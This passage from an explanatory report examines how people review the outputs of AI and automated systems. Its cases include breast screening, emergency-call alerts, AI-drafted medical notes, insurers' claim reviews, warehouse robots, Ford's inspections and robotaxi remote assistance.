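| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |

An overseer who corrects half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs would improve the first two systems but make the third worse. In every 1,000 cases, she would correct ten of the third system's errors and introduce 49 new ones. Upgrading to more accurate software could therefore cause a reviewer who used to reduce errors to increase them, even if she works the same way as before.

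This calculation gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally serious. A reviewer who adds 49 unnecessary follow-up calls but stops ten dangerous prescriptions may be well worth having.

To outperform a strong system, an overseer needs information that the system lacks and must recognise when it matters. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), combining independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula reliably gives better results than either alone, so people often do have such information. But they lose much of its value when they have to decide for themselves whether to follow the system. People who outperform the system are probably also better at recognising its mistakes, which would explain the gains in those cases.

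### Do explanations help?

Many systems explain their outputs, for example with a written rationale or a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the result. In interviews summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians regarded explanations as essential to trust, particularly when they disagreed with the system.

Explanations have not reliably improved the decisions people make with a system's help. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence led people and systems working together to outperform whichever of them did better alone.

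Sánchez gives some reasons why explanations may not expose errors. Many explanations are approximations that software calculates after the prediction, so they don't reproduce how the model reached it. A slight change to the input can alter the explanation, and two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output. A persuasive explanation may also make a wrong output more convincing.

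An explanation is more useful if it gives the overseer something to verify. If a chatbot refuses a claim and cites a clause in the warranty, a contact-centre worker can check whether the clause supports the refusal. A heat map shows a radiologist which part of the image influenced the software, but she still has to decide whether that part contains a tumour.

A general warning about the system may not help people catch its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

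The experiments may have given explanations too little chance to work, because people who are never told which outputs were wrong cannot learn which explanations to distrust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* suggests that the usual design of these experiments may contribute to the poor results, and calls for more research on how people learn from feedback.

### From the laboratory to daily work

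In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 main test cases, and in the eye-tracking study the tool was wrong in 28 of 60. Systems in clinical use err far less often, but a realistic error rate would make such experiments impractical. If a system were wrong once in 1,000 cases, each radiologist would have to read about 12,000 images to encounter 12 errors.

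This difference could bias the results in either direction. Readers who meet frequent errors may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, where months of correct outputs build trust. But a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody, so readers may take less care than they would with a patient. Working radiologists may also have earlier scans or a second reader to help catch mistakes.

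How often people miss a system's errors does not show whether the system does more harm than good. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 have cancer and the software fails to mark six of the cancers. If the readers' sensitivity for those six fell from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss about two more cancers than they would unaided. They would still find more cancers overall if the software's marks helped them find three more of the other 54. A screening trial such as MASAI can measure this net effect, which a test set made up largely of errors can't.

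The experiments are more useful for comparisons under the same conditions, such as between novices and experts or between two ways of displaying advice. They show that experience reduces the influence of wrong advice and that both missing and false marks can mislead people. These findings are more likely to apply in a hospital than the exact percentages are.

These findings are less certain to apply to other industries. Apart from the broad meta-analyses, all the experiments in this section tested clinicians, most of whom had years of training in the task that the software performed. A parcel sorter or contact-centre worker may have less expertise for judging the system's advice, but may also face errors that are easier to see. The break-even calculation works for their jobs too, but an employer would first have to measure how many errors its own staff correct and how many correct outputs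 they wrongly change.

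## How does human review work in healthcare?

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence that software and human reviewers can work well together. People who review emergency-call alerts, AI-drafted medical notes and insurance refusals have less time, less to check against or weaker feedback.

### Breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the women who need two readers and help find cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

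In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 7% of examinations scored 10, and 92% of the women had a single reader. The software failed to process the images of 342 women, so radiologists gave those images the standard reading.

For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks, so they formed their own view first. But they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers intended this as a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists quicker to recall women with high scores, among whom cancer is more common, and slower to recall the rest. The design relies on people's tendency to follow a system, so it helps only if the scores are good.

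The table combines the trial's main results with the interval cancer rates given earlier, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
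| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In one trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the saving in working time could be larger or smaller than 44%.

Most women in the AI-supported group had one reader instead of two. To judge whether this was safe, the researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI-supported group, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new method therefore met the researchers' standard, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

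The radiologists also often overruled the software. It flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. Their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised total recalls by about a third. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false alarms low.

Several conditions helped the radiologists do this. They had the complete images, and all but two of the sixteen had more than five years' screening experience. When they recalled a woman, further tests showed whether she had cancer. Detection was 20% higher with AI support among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned from those test results how far to trust the software, though chance could also explain the change.

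The trial did not measure overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. Many of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding these early could save lives, but some might never have needed treatment. AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Chance could explain that difference, but a good overall result could easily obscure poorer detection of one type of cancer.

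MASAI also had no group in which radiologists used the scores without the marks, so it cannot show how much the scores and the marks each helped. All four sites used the same make of scanner and the same AI product, and all were in southwest Sweden, where radiologists recall few women by international standards.

Colonoscopy trials suggest the same. Sánchez reviews the trial of 685 patients described earlier and another of 1,058 patients, in which software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the smaller trial, the gain came mainly from adenomas under 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. The trials also do not establish whether doctors who work with the software keep their skill without it.

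### Emergency calls

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a bystander's description, send an ambulance and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, assisted by software that analyses the calls and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second.

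Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this software over 16 months. Whenever it detected a possible arrest, they randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. They then used a national register to identify which patients had actually had an arrest.

The software was better than the dispatchers at detecting arrests. Across 169,049 calls, it picked up 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, and dispatchers picked up 77.5%. Yet showing them the alerts made little difference:

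| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls in which she gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

One reason is that the alerts could add little. The trial compared only arrests that the software had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognise too, and dispatchers without an alert missed only 9.5% of them. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, which was impossible even if dispatchers had followed every alert. A rough calculation from the results puts the effect of the alerts between about 2 points worse and 7 points better, so they may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

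The alerts also came when dispatchers were already close to recognising the arrest themselves. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared when it was hidden. They seem to have carried on with their questions and reached their conclusion about when they would have without the alert.

The dispatcher had reason to be cautious, because 82% of the alerts shown were false. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, false alarms outnumbered true ones because the event is uncommon. Fewer than 1% of the calls concerned an arrest. To find out whether an alert was correct, she had to ask the caller about the patient, as she would have done without the alert.

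Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the hidden ones. The dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have raised the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. A service with ambulances to spare might accept that trade-off, since a missed arrest is usually fatal. But a dispatcher deciding during a single call is poorly placed to make that choice for the whole city.

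The researchers concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and regretted not giving them more training. Training might help dispatchers recognise the arrests they still missed, but it would not make the alerts more accurate. The same dispatchers handled calls with alerts shown and calls with alerts hidden, so what they learned from seeing alerts may have improved their work on the other calls. There is little other evidence. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and organising the emergency response.

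### AI-drafted medical notes

Many doctors now use an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. Drafting the note is more than clerical work, because the software has to select what is important enough to include, and other doctors may rely on the note when they prescribe.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

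| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained something invented | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% |
| Contained any error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue. If 5.3% of drafts are potentially dangerous, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day.

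The true rate could be higher, because the doctors could report only the errors they noticed. They rated drafts from their own consultations, typically about four hours later. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. The software has probably changed since 2024, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to their current frequency.

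*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) also found omissions in all six products it compared. An omission is harder to catch by reading than a false statement. A doctor can spot a false diagnosis of diabetes when she reads the draft, but if the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, she has to remember the conversation to notice that it is missing.

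Doctors do make substantial corrections to AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with the final text of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. These doctors were clearly reading for medical content, but the sample included only notes with edits, so it could not show how often doctors sign a draft unread.

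In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), which covered 248 notes, doctors mostly added text to the AI's drafts. They added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, and they deleted nothing from at least half of the drafts. They may have been filling in what the software had left out. The small number of deletions could mean that the drafts contained few false statements, or that the doctors overlooked false statements.

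### How closely doctors read before signing

In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. Individual doctors' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor who changes little may be careless, or she may have straightforward patients and not mind the draft's style. Since 68% of the rated drafts contained no reported problem, signing some of them unchanged was reasonable. Taylor and colleagues had not yet matched the edits to the errors, so the results don't show how many dangerous mistakes got into the record.

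Some researchers use surveys to ask people directly how much they read, although people may overstate how carefully they check. Healthcare professionals surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had encountered errors checked more. The survey could not show whether people skipped material at random or focused on the passages most likely to be wrong.

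In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used ambient AI tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Errors were more common when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history, so doctors could reasonably check those notes more closely.

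Careful review takes up some of the time that the software saves. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that just reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. Recalling the consultation and adding what is missing takes longer. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload, Efficiency* (2026) found that clinicians in a network of emergency departments finished notes 3.4 hours earlier with AI. But the 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with the software and some without spent about as long editing one kind as the other, and much of the benefit came from starting sooner.

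Some doctors use AI drafts only for the parts of a clinical note where they consider the software reliable, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Judging this takes experience of where the software fails. Doctors may get little of that experience, because a doctor who misses an error will probably hear about it only if a patient or colleague notices it later.

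### Insurers' coverage decisions

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and they employ doctors to review such refusals. The evidence on these reviews comes from journalism and lawsuits rather than trials. Insurers also have a different incentive, because a wrong refusal harms the patient but saves the insurer money.

The ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how doctors at the health insurer Cigna reviewed claims flagged by a system called PxDx. The system compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted matches, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse a whole batch at once. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this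 way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file, let alone judge whether the patient needed a test.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for routine services. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

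The dispute over naviHealth is more about pressure on reviewers than about speed. The company, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing them with earlier patients. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), published by the health news outlet STAT, reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

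For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If staff had to meet such a target, they could hardly act on learning that a patient was recovering more slowly than expected. UnitedHealth replied that the prediction was a guide to the care a patient might need and was not used to make coverage decisions. It said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

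Families of patients filed a proposed class action in Minnesota in 2023. They alleged that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower than 90%. If so few patients appealed, the company would learn little about its other refusals. In February 2025, a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith go ahead and dismissed the rest. The ruling did not decide whether the software had replaced doctors' judgement.

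Medicare has adopted a similar review. In June 2025, the agency that runs it announced WISeR, a six-year test in six states, to begin in January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other tools to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud. The rules require a licensed clinician to make any refusal. They also give contractors a share of the money saved by refusals, adjusted for quality. Requiring a clinician is a weak protection by itself, since Cigna's doctors also signed the refusals in ProPublica's account. How much it protects patients depends on how long the clinicians spend on each case and what happens when they disagree with the software.

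### What reviewers have to work with

| | Time | Information | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Enough to read the images before seeing the marks | The full images | Can dismiss any score | Test results for recalled women, but late news of missed cancers |
| Emergency calls | Seconds, during a conversation | The same words as the software, plus answers to further questions | Can ignore any alert | The ambulance crew finds out, but the dispatcher may not |
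| AI-drafted notes | Whatever the doctor can spare between patients | Her memory of the consultation | Can change any word | Little, unless someone notices an error later |
| Coverage decisions | 1.2 seconds on average in the Cigna records | A code mismatch or a prediction, unless the reviewer opens the file | Can approve care on paper, but reportedly under targets at naviHealth | Appeals, which few patients make |

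Reviewers in every setting had formal authority to overrule the software, so that authority cannot explain why the results differ. The radiologists in MASAI also had time to form an independent view and often learned whether their recalls were right. The dispatchers had authority and training, but most of the alerts they received were false. Doctors who sign notes can check them against their own memory, which is a good source but fades through the day.

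The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and the quality of the evidence differ. A randomised trial measured the radiologists' results, while the account of insurers rests on leaked records, employees' statements and allegations that the companies dispute. Insurers could produce better evidence by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

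## How does human review work in warehouses, factories and driverless vehicles?

Much of the human review in warehouses, factories and driverless vehicles is exception handling. The system deals with routine cases alone and passes a person the cases it can't complete or scores as uncertain. One person can cover many machines this way, but sees only what the system sends. The evidence comes mainly from company statements and accident investigations, so it is weaker than the trial evidence on breast screening.

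### Exceptions in warehouses

A robot that picks goods from a bin first photographs the contents. Software chooses an item and a spot to grip, and the robot lifts the item and scans its barcode. If the grasp fails, the robot usually tries again. After repeated failures, it alerts a worker on the warehouse floor, who can move the item by hand, or a remote worker, who marks a better spot to grip on the camera image. The robot then tries again using the marked spot.

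Some exceptions need almost no verification. A robot can sense that its gripper is empty, and a scanner can detect that it hasn't read a barcode. The worker only has to fix the problem, for example by flattening a creased label or typing in the address. Suspected damage is harder to verify because it requires judgement. If software flags a crushed box, a worker on the floor can open it and look inside, but a remote worker has only the picture.

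Some errors never raise an exception. If a robot lifts two thin packets that have stuck together, it may scan one barcode and carry on. The customer then gets an extra packet, and the warehouse may find out only when it counts its stock. Workers who review only exceptions won't catch these errors, so someone also has to check a sample of the orders that raised none.

Companies that make or run the robots publish most of the performance figures, and these can be hard to interpret. In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that picks and stores items. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and could ask a person for help with an item it couldn't move. The 75% figure doesn't measure how often a person has to help, because the other 25% of item types could make up far more or far less than a quarter of the picks, depending on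 how often customers order them.

Even an accurate intervention rate is of little use for planning staffing without the time each intervention takes. Suppose a robot makes 500 picks an hour and needs help with 2% of them, or ten an hour. A floor worker who spends two minutes on each, including the walk, could handle three robots. A remote worker who needs 15 seconds to mark a spot could handle 24, but could not pick up dropped items.

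### Cameras on the assembly line

Ford, the US carmaker, uses cameras to check its workers' assembly. MENA TECH describes two systems developed by Ford: AiTriz, introduced in December 2024, analyses live video, and MAIVS uses smartphone pictures at more than 700 workstations. The systems check that each vehicle has the right interior trim and that every electrical connection is properly fitted. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford has camera inspection in 33 plants. When the software finds a fault, it alerts the operator, who can correct it before the part moves down the line.

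This operator can verify an alert more easily than most overseers can, because the connection is in front of her. She can look at it or push on it and find out immediately whether the alert was right. But if the software passes a loose connection, no alert prompts her to check it.

The cameras also can't detect a fault in the design. If the design specifies a hose that is too short to last, every vehicle will have the same short hose, correctly fitted. Finding such a problem before production takes someone who can predict how a part will fail, which was the job of the veteran engineers in Ford's widely reported change of course.

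### What Ford said about its engineers

In June 2026, news outlets reported that Ford had rehired about 350 veteran engineers after AI fell short at quality control. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes two executives from a 24 June press call, the source of much of the coverage. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, and had "brought back technical specialists". Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product. He said Ford had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers, whose knowledge the tools needed.

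The executives did admit that automation had disappointed them, but in the quoted remarks neither said that Ford had dismissed engineers to make way for AI.

Ford's written statements are more guarded. In the press release that followed the call, Ford (2026), the company mentions "roughly 300 veteran engineers" who run mandatory weekly design reviews, but does not say that AI fell short. In a later statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. The 350 figure therefore covers more than returning employees, and Ford's statements don't give the number who returned.

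Several commentators gave a simpler account. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, wrote that Ford had fired many engineers and replaced them with AI, and IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* put the number in the hundreds. An AI-generated database entry, OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), attributed 94 recalls to replacing engineers. Rosenholtz inferred that the veterans had returned temporarily to train their own replacements. None of this appears in Ford's statements. The claim about recalls is especially doubtful because a recall can cover cars built years earlier, before Ford had its current camera systems.

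It is also unclear how much the engineers improved quality. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new vehicles by the research firm JD Power (2026), with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. But over the same few years, Ford merged its engineering, manufacturing and supply teams, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, where the software testing may have mattered more than hardware reviews.

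The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it can't show whether a part will fail in the fourth year. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States, and Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator". If he is right, newer models should have fewer recalls over the next few years. Fewer recalls would be better evidence than the survey, but they still wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers' work and how much from the other changes.

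### Watching a car that rarely fails

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software makes a mistake. The driver can step in without a request from the software, and so can in principle catch errors it has not detected. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed that this safeguard can fail badly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the crash.

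The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. They called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no adequate means of preventing it. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed that the driver was not watching.

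The crash fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited decades earlier. A safety driver can work many shifts in which looking away has no consequences. Putting someone in the seat did not ensure that anyone was watching the road, though one crash can't show how often safety drivers stop paying attention.

### How remote assistance works

A driverless taxi has no safety driver, but its software can send a request for help to a remote assistant. Seven US companies described remote assistance in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, and their descriptions match on most of the steps.

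First, the car's software detects an uncertain situation, such as an unusual road closure. According to Motional's letter, its cars then typically stop or slow to a very low speed and send the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars may also request help as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed without it. The question can be as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

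The request then goes to an available assistant. At Waymo, this assistant comes from a common pool and must be certified for that type of request. Assistants at Zoox, a robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's next planned action. Motional's assistants have access to the outside cameras and sensors but can't see or hear inside the cabin.

The assistant answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car's software checks the suggestion against its view of the road and decides whether and how to carry it out. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, from request to answer. The assistant then returns to the pool and may never deal with that car again. If Motional's assistants can't resolve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and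 the company may send someone to it.

The companies differ in how much an assistant can do. The table combines their letters with the network delays that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected. The delays are one-way averages in milliseconds (ms) unless marked otherwise, and they exclude the assistant's thinking time.

| Company | What the assistant can do | Direct control of movement | Network delay |
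|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path or direct it to a safe stop | None | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None | 200 ms |
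| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never used outside training | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None | 333 ms at worst |

Network delay matters most when a person is steering the vehicle remotely. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe delay for giving a vehicle remote advice.

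When a remote assistant advises a stopped driverless car, the time she takes to look and answer usually matters more than the network delay. A school bus can extend its stop arms in those seconds. Her answer would then be out of date, so the car has to detect the change itself.

Remote assistants do not have to monitor the road through long uneventful periods, as safety drivers do, because they work only when the car requests help. But this depends on the car's software detecting when it is uncertain. The software in the Tempe car misread the scene without treating this as a reason to request help, and a remote assistant would not have had time to prevent the crash even if it had. Waymo says its requests for assistance are not designed for avoiding collisions, which it leaves to the car.

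### When the assistant is wrong

All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The office doubts the companies' general assurance because, in the school bus case in Austin, the car acted on an assistant's wrong answer.

Both the assurance and the doubt could be justified, because a car can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car requests help because its software cannot reliably tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting a "No". The check is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions the software could not resolve itself. This is an inference from how the companies describe their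 systems, since the published account of the Austin case does not explain why the car accepted the answer.

The Austin case of January 2026 was one of a series. The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district reported at least 19 similar cases, and in December Waymo recalled its software to correct the problem. Those earlier inquiries mainly concerned the software's driving, whereas in the January case, according to an official account, an assistant gave a wrong answer.

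Nobody outside the companies can say how common such wrong answers are. Senator Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential. Waymo sent its letter on 17 February, five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin. In *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied only that Aurora's assistants do not operate the trucks.

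The companies check their assistants' work internally. Tesla's senior assistants audit a random selection of help requests, and May Mobility turns poorly handled ones into training simulations. These reviews should produce an error rate for each type of question, which would be more informative than a count of crashes because a wrong answer often causes no crash, as in Austin.

### How many cars one assistant can cover

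All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. This frequency affects the quality of review as well as its cost, because an assistant with a queue of requests has to hurry or keep cars waiting.

Suppose an assistant covers 40 cars, each car sends one request an hour and each request takes her one minute. She is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, or 67% of her time. Requests may still have to wait, because they don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of *u* / (2(1 − *u*)) minutes before she can start on one, where *u* is the share of her time in use.

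| Requests per hour | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

When requests rise from 40 to 57 an hour, an assistant's work increases by less than half, but the average wait becomes more than nine times as long. An employer who tries to keep an assistant busy all the time will therefore leave cars stopped in the road.

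If bad weather tripled the requests to 120 an hour, answering them would take 120 minutes of work each hour. The company would need at least two assistants working without a pause. With a third, each would be busy 67% of the time again. If only one assistant were on duty and the cars stopped until she answered, about 20 of the 40 cars would be standing still at any moment, because she can answer only 60 requests an hour, which is as many as 20 moving cars would send.

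Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, close to the invented ratio of 40 to one. The working ratio is probably lower because not every car is on the road at once.

These figures also imply an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which Waymo provides about 400,000 rides. Even if every assistant were always busy, that would be less than two minutes of human attention per ride, and the true average must be lower because assistants need some idle time. The number of requests can't be estimated from this limit, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers.

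Better software should reduce the need for help, and Waymo reports that its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Because these figures are shares, they don't establish whether the total fell, but the assistants' work appears to have changed. If software takes over the easy requests, those that remain may take longer to answer, and a company could need more assistants than the number of requests suggests.

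### When every car asks at once

The calculation assumes that each car needs help independently of the others. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights in much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a response, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

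The request for confirmation was a precaution that, on an ordinary day, would have delayed a car by a few seconds at an occasional broken light. During the power cut, it affected many cars within minutes. To fix this, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. This reduces the load on assistants by removing some of the human review.

The companies say that losing contact with an assistant is not dangerous, because the car can stop safely by itself. Aurora's trucks should pull off the road if nobody responds. Senator Markey's office sees the same feature as evidence that the cars depend on people. Both claims can be true, since a car may be able to stop without help but need help to continue. Stopping may be safe for one car and its passengers, but many stopped cars could block a junction that a fire engine needs to cross.

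Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. Taking taxis out of service works well if requests build up over an hour or two, but it helps less with cars already on the road when the power fails.

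## How does human review work in customer service and shops?

Contact centres arrange human review in three main ways. A worker may approve replies that software suggests, take over conversations that a chatbot can't finish, or read a sample of past conversations. Shops use people in similar ways to check what cameras detect. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, a tribunal and the companies themselves, so it shows more about how review fails than how often it does.

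### Replies that software suggests

In the first arrangement, software reads a customer's message and drafts an answer. The worker sees the message, the draft and usually the customer's account, and can send the draft, change it or write her own. She has as long as the customer will wait, which may be under a minute if she has several chats open.

No reply goes out without the agent's approval, and she can ask the customer a question before she answers. She is likely to notice a draft that conflicts with something on her screen, such as one with the wrong order number. A misstated rule is much harder to catch because she has to know the rule or look it up, as with the draft warranty reply discussed earlier.

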